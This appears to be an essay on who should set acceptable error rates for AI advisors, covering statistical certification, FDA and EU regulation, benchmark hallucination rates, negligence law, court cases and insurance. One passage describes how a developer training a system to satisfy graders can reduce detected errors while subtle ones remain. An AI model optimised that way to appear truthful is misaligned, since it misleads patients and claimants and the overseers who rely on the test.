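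The argument for a public limit is stronger because AI advisors have so many users. If the roughly 40 million people worldwide who consult ChatGPT about their health each day asked one question each, an error rate of 1% would produce 400,000 wrong answers a day. A company that lowers one threshold changes the advice given to all its users, while a careless doctor harms only his or her own patients. The company's decision is therefore more like setting a standard for drinking water than exercising clinical judgement. Governments sometimes write error limits into law, as Congress has for food assistance payments. According to Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, no major jurisdiction has publicly settled on an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI.

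### Fixing the number before the test

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage procedure that separates the value judgement from the engineering. In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the conditions, ε, under which the system must meet it. For a system that sorts benefit claims, ε might cover spelling mistakes and changes of wording. They compare δ to a speed limit, which allows some deaths in return for mobility, and insist that engineers cannot derive δ and that developers may not choose it themselves.

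In the second stage, a statistical test, the tester takes an input that the system classifies correctly and makes many small random changes to it, all within ε. For each altered version, the tester records the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the tester can calculate how often the system's confidence in a wrong answer would be high enough to count as a failure. If they don't, a mathematical transformation may make them fit. The tester repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system is certified only if the resulting upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, so an outside laboratory could run it.

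The proposal is modeled on aviation. Aircraft designers must show that a safety-critical function such as flight control will fail no more than 10⁻⁹ times an hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. Levy and Perl say experts arrived at this figure through decades of deliberation and public commitment. They use the same figure to illustrate how an authority might certify a car's automatic emergency brake, but they give no measurements from a real brake.

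That figure would be very hard to verify with their method. The margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can differ from the true average. To certify a rate of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the inequality requires ln(100) / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) samples, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, even if the system makes no errors. At a million samples a second, that would take 73,000 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative and could keep safe systems off the market.

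Levy and Perl also admit that the test's assumptions can fail for language models. When researchers swapped single characters in sentences to imitate typing errors, the confidence scores often did not follow a bell curve, even after the transformation, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The estimates can still be good. In one check against an exhaustive count, the method estimated that a model handled 94.44% of altered sentences correctly, and the true figure was 94.61%. Levy and Perl suggest restoring the guarantee by testing other changes, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning, for which the scores usually do fit the curve. But claimants make typing errors, so an authority that left those errors out of its tests would not be certifying the service as people use it.

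Another problem with using the test on an AI advisor is that it measures stability rather than truth. It starts with inputs the system already gets right and measures whether small changes cause errors. An advisor that always gives the wrong deadline for an appeal, however the claimant words the question, would lose no points for that error. An authority would need a separate test of whether the answers are true.

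### How many answers a limit requires

The obvious test of truth is to ask the advisor questions and count its errors. Suppose it answers *n* independently drawn questions and graders find no errors. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, we can rule out any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline case is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the borderline *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the test finds one error, the borderline *p* rises to about 4.7/*n*.

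| Limit to prove, with 95% confidence | Answers needed if none is wrong | Answers needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion |

A limit of 1% is therefore easy to check, and a government laboratory could check a limit of 0.1%. Nobody could verify the aviation figure by grading answers.

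The burden of proof also makes the real standard stricter than the published one. With a limit of 1%, an advisor whose true error rate is 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers in a row without an error. One with a rate of 0.1% still fails about a quarter of the time. If the authority instead graded 2,000 answers and allowed up to 12 errors, the advisor with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 79% of the time, and the authority would have slightly better assurance that the true rate was below 1%. The authority therefore has to choose the size of the test as well as the limit, because a test that is too small keeps many advisors that meet the limit from the public.

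Grading errors restrict how low a limit can usefully be set. If graders wrongly mark down 1% of right answers, even a perfect advisor has only about a 5% chance of having 300 answers in a row marked correct. In the Stanford-led study of legal research tools, an additional grader disagreed with the original label on roughly one answer in seven. At that level of disagreement, a 1% limit on legal answers would mean very little until the authority had settled what counts as an error. The authority would also have to test advisors on questions people actually ask, and repeat the test for each group it wanted to protect. Proving a rate below 1% separately for England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland takes about 1,200 answers without an error, 300 for each.

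### Bodies that judge statements

An authority could set a standard for individual statements instead of limiting a system's error rate. Evans and colleagues propose a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that an AI system should have recognised as too likely to be false. They describe certification bodies that would assess whether a whole system is reliably truthful, and adjudication bodies that would rule on particular statements when somebody challenged them. Together, these bodies would judge systems before and after release. Industry could set them up, or a legislature could create them and enforce their standards.

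Evans and colleagues argue that AI should meet stricter standards than people do. The law often punishes human lies only if the speaker meant to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine, and companies restrain their employees partly because an employee can be personally liable. High standards may also have fewer drawbacks for AI, because an authority can monitor a machine closely and few people would defend its right to lie. Their standard for negligence depends on what AI systems of the day could have detected, so a developer who releases a small, cheap model might be negligent over an error that a better model would have caught, such as the false claim that adding a parent to a birth certificate takes a court order.

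One objection is that such a body can reward only what its judges find credible, so a developer who trains a system to satisfy them may get persuasive answers rather than true ones. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and the judges catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 55 in all. The developer removes those kinds of error, which leaves 5 obvious and 40 subtle, and the judges find about 12 at the next test. The measured error rate has fallen by more than three-quarters but the true rate by only 55%, and nearly all the remaining errors are subtle ones that a patient or claimant would probably miss too.

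The defence is to judge answers by a better method than the one the system had to satisfy. In medicine, a biopsy or a later diagnosis can show whether an answer was right. A benefits answer can be checked against a tribunal's decision. This works less well for legal questions that no court has decided. Evans and colleagues also concede that every mechanism for judging truth will make mistakes. They want systems to be free to propose unconventional views, and adjudicators not to be strongly bound by precedent, so that a wrong ruling does not become fixed as official truth.

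In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a new legal duty for companies that provide the models. It would require them to reduce "careless speech" and to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. By careless speech they mean plausible, confident answers that contain factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Each answer may do little damage, but they fear that together such answers will degrade shared knowledge. They looked for an existing duty in European human rights law and in the EU's rules on AI, online platforms and product liability, and found only limited duties in particular sectors.

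This duty to reduce careless statements would cover more than a ban on clear falsehoods. Digital platforms full of slightly overconfident answers would breach it even if no single sentence were bad enough for an adjudicator to rule against. But careless statements are harder to count than false ones, and the duty includes no threshold for how far a provider must reduce them. A regulator or a court would still have to choose a number or decide case by case.

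### An eye test with fixed targets

Regulators have sometimes judged medical AI against numerical standards set in advance. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. It tells a primary care clinic whether to send the patient to an eye specialist, without needing a doctor to interpret the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018.

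*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and analysed 819 of them. The system achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% against a target of 85%, and a specificity of 90.7% against a target of 82.5%. A specialist reading centre established who had the disease by grading more detailed images than the system received. A body that judges whether statements are true would need this kind of independent check.

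If 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, a system that only just meets both targets misses 30 of them and sends 140 healthy people to a specialist. Somebody judged those error rates acceptable, but no statute contains either target. The manufacturer of a medical device usually draws up the trial plan and the FDA reviews it, so a company and an agency make the value judgement, and the public sees it afterwards, if at all. Only 198 of the patients analysed in this trial had the disease, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The true sensitivity could therefore have been below 85%, and the agency in effect decided that this much uncertainty was acceptable.

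IDx-DR shows that a regulator can hold an AI system to explicit limits on both false positives and false negatives. It was an easy case in one respect, because the system answered the same question for every patient and had only a few possible outputs.

### The FDA's plan for generative AI

Limits are harder to set for advisors that write free text. Many people already consult consumer chatbots about their health, but MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the US market uses generative AI in a regulated way. In a discussion paper from August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA tries to work out how it might judge such devices. The agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

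The paper ranks a device's functions on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, from giving information that does not direct the user, through information that directs an action and action under supervision, to fully autonomous action (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026). The second is how serious the consequences of relying on an incorrect output would be, from limited to severe. A program that explains what blood pressure is would rank low on both axes, while one that changed insulin doses by itself would rank high. The higher a function ranks, the more evidence its maker might have to supply. The FDA also suggests that functions for patients may carry more risk than those for clinicians because patients are less able to recognise errors (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative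 AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

The FDA is considering testing the devices with what it calls a competency-based approach, similar to the way doctors are evaluated, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) describes two steps. A device would first take the equivalent of a medical board exam, covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and performance across different populations. It would then undergo some real-world testing, which might be a review of old cases or a "shadow" deployment, in which the system runs in a clinic without affecting care. Monitoring could continue after release, because performance drifts as patients and models change.

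The paper gives no tolerable error rate. It suggests that the FDA might compare a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician in practice". Fischhoff and colleagues called this kind of approach bootstrapping. If the median doctor misses one emergency in ten, an AI advisor that misses as many could pass. A public body would make the decision, but the tolerable error rate would come from how well doctors currently perform.

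Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA also does not say how much scrutiny each part of the grid would bring, or which software counts as a medical device. The second omission matters more for the public, because a chatbot that falls outside the definition faces no exam at all.

### What doctors and companies told the FDA

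The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The American Medical Association has called for oversight in proportion to risk. Groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their request is reasonable where a doctor cannot test a device, but it weakens the case for letting the professions decide how many errors are tolerable, because that case rests partly on their answering for mistakes.

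Businesses mostly accepted the grid but disputed how the FDA would use it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants clear criteria for placing a device on them, with worked examples, because it expects makers to describe similar devices differently without them. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around a category instead of reducing the risk. Both warnings seem right, and supporters of a public limit should take them seriously whatever the Chamber's interests.

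The Chamber also wants the FDA to count the harm from sending people to hospital needlessly as well as the harm from failing to send them. That is sound too, since ChatGPT Health often made both mistakes in the Mount Sinai test.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce disagrees with the FDA about patients. It says that a function is not riskier merely because a patient uses it, and that the risk depends on whether adequate safeguards come between the output and a clinical decision. A tool that collects points to raise at a later appointment is indeed safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. But the Chamber also says that the assessment should reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output first, and usually nobody does when patients use an advisor at home. Many of these tools would therefore rank as high on the Chamber's own test as the FDA suggests.

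Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, states license doctors and the federal government regulates devices, and an AI that passes an exam and then practises medicine seems to be both a doctor and a device. The FDA expressly leaves open whether it would need new powers. Utah has made its own regulatory agreement with a company whose AI renews prescriptions. If state and federal authorities can both claim the decision, saying that "the public authority" should set the limit does not settle which of them sets it.

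### Who decides what is "appropriate" in the EU

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, a binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life (Article 15). The provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. The hospital or agency that runs the system receives these instructions, but a patient or claimant may never see them. Article 9 also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but does not specify who judges that.

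In practice the provider makes the first judgement, because it runs the risk assessment. For most kinds of high-risk system it also certifies its own compliance. European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, are writing detailed technical standards, and the law presumes that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard complies. Industry experts do much of the work in these bodies. Levy and Perl observe that neither article specifies what form the evidence must take, and that current AI standards are almost all about process, so a company can follow them without showing that its system's error rate is below any given level. Parliament and the member states have decided in public that accuracy must be appropriate, but have largely left companies to decide what error rate that permits.

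The Act's high-risk rules also cover only some uses of AI. They apply to AI that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, AI that helps courts research and apply the law, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU product rules. They may not cover a chatbot that explains benefit rules without assessing anyone's claim, or a research tool for solicitors.

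Under the Act as passed in 2024, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as benefits and courts, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Slow rules and changing models

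Delays like this are the most familiar complaint against public limits. The FDA has been no faster. It published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. Covington expects that formal policy on generative AI could also take months or years. In the meantime, people will receive a great many answers from AI advisors.

Regulators can move sooner by deciding individual cases. From 2020 the FDA approved plans that let makers of AI devices make specified changes after release, several years before Congress authorised such plans and the agency issued guidance on them. This helps companies that apply, but outsiders have to infer the policy from the decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to set the limit openly. Levy and Perl's division of labour is a better reply. How much harm people will tolerate from a wrong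 appeal deadline probably changes slowly, so a legislature could take two years to set δ while a technical agency updates the tests every few months.

The tests have to be repeated because the models change. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update. If grading an answer takes ten minutes, a test of 3,000 answers takes 500 hours, which a company can manage once a year but perhaps not once a week. Automated grading takes less staff time but introduces its own errors. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. Many companies build their advisors on another company's general model, so they may not control the updates. The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect such changes.

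The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that industry and doctors were already divided on the agency's powers in January 2025. The device makers' lobby AdvaMed said that the agency's existing tools before and after release were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology said that its approval pathways needed updating. Monitoring works best for errors that come to light. A hospital will probably notice a run of missed emergencies, but when an advisor wrongly tells a carer not to claim an allowance, no one reports it. For benefits, the regulator would therefore have to keep asking test questions itself.

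### Capture and open-ended questions

If a public body can decide what counts as true, interested parties have a reason to try to control it. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could turn the evaluation of AI truthfulness into censorship and propaganda. For example, a government that wants to spend less on benefits has a reason to tolerate AI advisors that discourage people from claiming them. Companies also have reasons to influence the limit, and they supply much of the expertise that regulators need. The Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to develop its evaluation standards with industry and standards bodies. The FDA also has more than one aim. When it announced the discussion paper, the FDA (2026) linked it to the Trump administration's priority of bringing innovative medical products to market faster.

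Levy and Perl model their proposal on aviation, and note that nobody has attributed the crash of a commercial aircraft to a failure of software certified under the industry's main standard. That is still true after the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, because the flight-control software did what its specification required. But the specification was dangerous because it let the software act on false readings from a single sensor, and the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A certificate for an AI advisor would have the same weakness if the company chose the test questions.

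If the authority published the limit, the questions from past tests and the graded answers, critics could repeat the work and detect capture more easily. Publication would not prevent capture, but the alternatives have similar problems. A company that sets its own limit can serve its own interests directly, and a professional body has members to protect. Voters can at least remove a government, although few of them will base their vote on this issue.

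Open-ended questions are perhaps the most serious difficulty. The FDA says in its paper that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" to a generative device, DHInsights reports. An error rate measured on 3,000 test questions applies to similar questions, but people will also ask different ones. The FDA answers that nobody tests a medical student on every case either. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a student who can recognise a heart attack in an exam will generally recognise one described in other words. By contrast, the language models that Levy and Perl discuss switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time after minor changes in wording.

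An authority can respond by approving tasks instead of whole systems. It could allow an advisor to answer questions about drug interactions, test it on those, and require it to decline everything else, much as the SRA barred Garfield from proposing case law. This suits a product with a declared purpose, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot, which answers questions about drugs, evictions and benefits in the same conversation and whose maker can say that it offers only general information.

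## The case for leaving it to buyers, insurers and courts

Users of a general chatbot differ in how much error they can tolerate. A solicitor looking for arguments to try in an appeal may welcome ten suggestions even if four are wrong, because reading the cases will expose the bad ones. A parent working out a dose of children's paracetamol wants a right answer or none. Any single limit on errors would be too strict for the solicitor or too loose for the parent, so people who favour the market think that nobody should set one. Instead, buyers would choose among advisors with different error rates, and firms would pay for the harm their carelessness causes. A firm would then keep reducing errors as long as doing so cost less than the lost sales and damages it prevented.

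This arrangement already exists in part, since developers mostly set their own performance targets and no public authority has told OpenAI or Google how often a general chatbot may guess.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes figures showing how much developers differ. Its benchmark consists of difficult factual questions in several fields, including health and law, with a penalty for wrong guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues say in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that they designed it to help users choose a model for their own field. In autumn 2026, the hallucination rates of leading models ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026) to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

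Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% therefore measures how often it gave a wrong answer when it didn't know the right one, not how often it was wrong across all questions. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5 has a rate of 50%. One that gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40 has a rate of 20%, although it makes twice as many errors.

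A buyer needs to know what share of all questions a model gets wrong, and can calculate this for three models from the published figures. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a hallucination rate of 50%, so it must have been right about 65% of the time and wrong about 17%. The last three columns of the table give each model's value per 100 questions when a right answer is worth 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −*c*.

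| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Value if *c* = 0.25 | Value if *c* = 1 | Value if *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | about 2% | 47 | 46 | about 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | about 5% | 57 | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | 61 | 48 | about −91 |

Opus is the best choice for buyers, such as the solicitor, for whom the harm of a wrong answer is less than about 0.6 times the benefit of a right one. Carbon is best when the harm is between about 0.6 and 4 times the benefit, and Argon is best above that. This is probably the best evidence for the market view, because three buyers with different needs would rightly choose three different products. A legal limit of, say, 5% wrong answers on these questions would rule out Opus, the product that suits the solicitor.

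Developers can also quickly change how often their models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Between Google's Argon and Carbon, by contrast, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, but the share of all questions answered wrongly roughly doubled. Some of these changes may be unintended, since training a model for one purpose can alter its behaviour elsewhere, but a developer who measures the rate before release and ships the model has accepted that rate.

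Errors appear to fall without a legal limit. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. A year later the leading models scored around 50, on a version from which the firm had removed the easiest questions. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from buyers' demand for fewer errors and how much from better factual recall. Buyers evidently care about more than errors. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its rate of 59%, ranked second on the firm's overall index of ability, which many buyers will look at first.

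### Figures that buyers can trust

Buyers can choose sensibly only if the error rates they see are accurate and comparable. On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first reported the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within about three hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also lowered the figure for Astra's predecessor from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that users could make meaningful comparisons. A buyer who looked up Artificial Analysis would have found 51% for Astra and 92% for its predecessor. The two organisations clearly measured different things, and a hospital manager could not tell from the phrase "hallucination rate" which measure is closer to the hospital's work.

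Figures also change as people pass them on. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a rate close to the one Artificial Analysis lists for Argon. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 11%.

The law can help by punishing false claims. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 and, according to Healthcare Dive, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same rate. The Texas Attorney General's office investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, at least four of which were giving Pieces patient data in real time. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

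Texas and Pieces settled in September 2024. Pieces paid nothing, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, but accepted stricter marketing rules. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the agreement's disclosure requirements. Texas relied on its existing law against deceptive trade practices and needed no new statute on AI.

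Proving the claimed rate would have required a very large test. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At ten minutes each, that is 50,000 hours of a clinician's time. A hospital can't repeat such a test before it buys, so it has to rely on the seller's honesty and on someone like the attorney general to enforce it.

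The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, took a similar approach to DoNotPay, a company that sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot's output matched the work of a human lawyer. The FTC's final order, issued in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. DoNotPay may no longer advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim.

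In both cases the authorities enforced the seller's own promise and left the choice of error rate to the seller. This fits the market view because it gives buyers better information without imposing a limit on them. But a company that publishes an error rate risks an investigation if the rate is wrong, and it can avoid that risk by publishing nothing or by saying only that its product is "advanced", which nobody can check. Unless large buyers insist on error rates, punishing companies for false ones could lead them to publish fewer.

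### When a precaution is worth its cost

Courts enter when an error has already hurt someone. In most countries a person who sues over careless advice must show that the adviser failed to take reasonable care, and American law has a well-known formula for what is reasonable. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard was partly to blame for its loss. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

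*B* < *P* × *L*.

Having someone aboard during working hours would have cost little compared with the risk of losing the barge, so Hand found the owner partly at fault.

Suppose a benefits advisor makes harmful errors in 4 of every 1,000 answers, each costing the user $500. For 5 cents an answer, the developer could have a second program check every answer and reduce the harmful errors to 1 in 1,000. The check would save users 0.003 × $500, or $1.50 an answer, which is thirty times its cost, so a developer who leaves it out is negligent by Hand's test. A further check that cost 30 cents an answer and halved the remaining errors would save only 0.0005 × $500, or 25 cents, so the developer wouldn't be negligent for omitting it. The tolerable error rate for this task is therefore 1 in 1,000, although nobody set it in advance.

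If the same errors concerned office opening hours and cost users $5 each, the first check would save only 1.5 cents an answer, less than the 5 cents it costs. A regulator would have to write separate rules for deadlines and opening hours, whereas the same formula covers both.

Declining to answer is also a precaution. Its burden is the expected benefit of a right answer, and it prevents the expected harm of a wrong one, so Hand's test gives the same cut-off as the confidence threshold. A court that applied the test to a chatbot's answer would be choosing a threshold, using its own estimate of the damages in place of *c*.

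A firm that does not bear the loss may still skip the check. In the benefits advisor example, with a million answers a day, the check costs the developer $50,000 a day and saves users $1.5 million. If only one harmed user in a hundred sues and recovers the $500, skipping the check adds just $15,000 a day in damages, so the developer saves $35,000. The check covers its cost only if at least one harmed user in thirty recovers the money. Lost customers could make up the difference, but only if users find out that the advisor was wrong and hold it against the company.

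Even when negligence law works perfectly, users bear the cost of the remaining errors. A developer who runs the 5-cent check has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the 1,000 harmful errors that still occur each day, which cost users a total of half a million dollars. Strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm whether or not it was careless, would move that cost to the developer. Choosing between the two rules means deciding who should pay for unavoidable errors, and buyers and sellers can't settle that between themselves.

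### What courts do with warnings

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Before booking a round trip from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt consulted a chatbot on Air Canada's website, which replied that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. When Air Canada refused a refund, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's online small claims tribunal without a lawyer.

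In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website. He also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

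Rivers did not use any version of Hand's formula. The decision does not discuss how often the chatbot was wrong or what it would have cost to correct it. Rivers treated the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page as enough to show a lack of care. The decision also leaves open the effect of disclaimers, because Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never produced them. A small claims decision like this does not bind other courts.

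In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely described Walters as accused of embezzling money from a gun rights foundation. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three independent grounds: no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could show no recoverable damages.

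The first ground rested largely on warnings. OpenAI gave its users a general warning that ChatGPT can be wrong. According to AEI, an American think tank, Riehl also received specific warnings in this conversation that ChatGPT could not open the link he had supplied and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and he found within 90 minutes that it had done so here.

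Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would hallucinate. The court replied that this would be strict liability, since no amount of care would protect a developer. Kalai and colleagues' proof that training on text alone produces some errors partly supports the court, but a developer can always take the further precaution of making the model answer fewer questions. Walters offered no evidence about what a careful developer would have done, and OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that its efforts were "industry-leading". A better-prepared plaintiff could ask why the model guessed when a competitor's would have declined to answer, and could now cite published hallucination rates.

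*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the lawsuit terrible and warns against reading much into it, but still draws two implications relevant to the market view. If general disclaimers are enough to defeat such claims, there is little point in bringing them. If courts measure care by the standards of the industry, OpenAI in effect sets the standard it has to meet.

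A warning costs a developer almost nothing. If one sentence at the bottom of the screen protected the benefits advisor's developer from all claims, the developer would have no financial reason to pay 5 cents for the check, however many losses the check prevented. The market argument therefore depends heavily on how much protection courts give developers who post warnings. *Walters* doesn't hold that a warning defeats every claim, because the judge asked what a reader in Riehl's position would believe. Riehl was a journalist who had caught the system inventing things before, and a frightened patient at night is in a different position. Experiments could test whether warnings change what users do, but courts have mostly assumed an answer.

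Statutes also restrict disclaimers. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business can't use a contract term or notice to exclude liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and does not require an injured person to prove negligence. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for missing a benefit because of a wrong answer.

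A German decision suggests that companies may be liable for what their AI writes even when it appears among search results. Voss reports that in May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, because the summaries were Google's "own statement". The reported reasoning resembles that in *Moffatt*. Voss's article gives a doubtful rate for Carbon, however, so its account of the judgment may also be inaccurate.

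Lawsuits filed in 2026 raise the question directly for medical advice. In July a Florida man sued OpenAI over advice that allegedly almost killed him (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). Another plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on mental health treatment (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy say that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). No court had tested these allegations when the reports appeared.

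All three complaints accuse OpenAI of giving medical advice without a licence. This has little to do with Hand's test, because practising medicine without a licence is illegal even if the advice is excellent. If courts accepted that theory, a chatbot's error rate might hardly matter, and the limit on medical advice would depend on licensing rules that legislatures and medical boards control. A ruling on negligence would be more useful to people who want courts to set the limit, since a judge would have to say what care a developer owes a patient.

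### Insurance and exclusions

Insurance can put a price today on an uncertain future judgment. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began to offer a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The insurer assesses the system, agrees an expected level of performance with the buyer, and pays if performance falls below that level and causes a loss. For example, if the parties expect a chatbot to be right 95% of the time and it drops to 85%, the policy can cover losses from the decline.

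An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has good reason to test an AI advisor carefully, and it can charge less for one that makes fewer errors. It can also adjust the premium at each renewal, much sooner than most legislatures would act. A small clinic that can't assess an AI advisor itself can use the premium as a guide to how risky the insurer thinks it is.

But such a policy doesn't make the expected level of error a good one. The 5,000 errors the parties expected may lead to no payment, and the patients or claimants who receive those wrong answers had no part in the agreement. An insurer will cover a poor advisor if the premium is high enough and few victims file claims.

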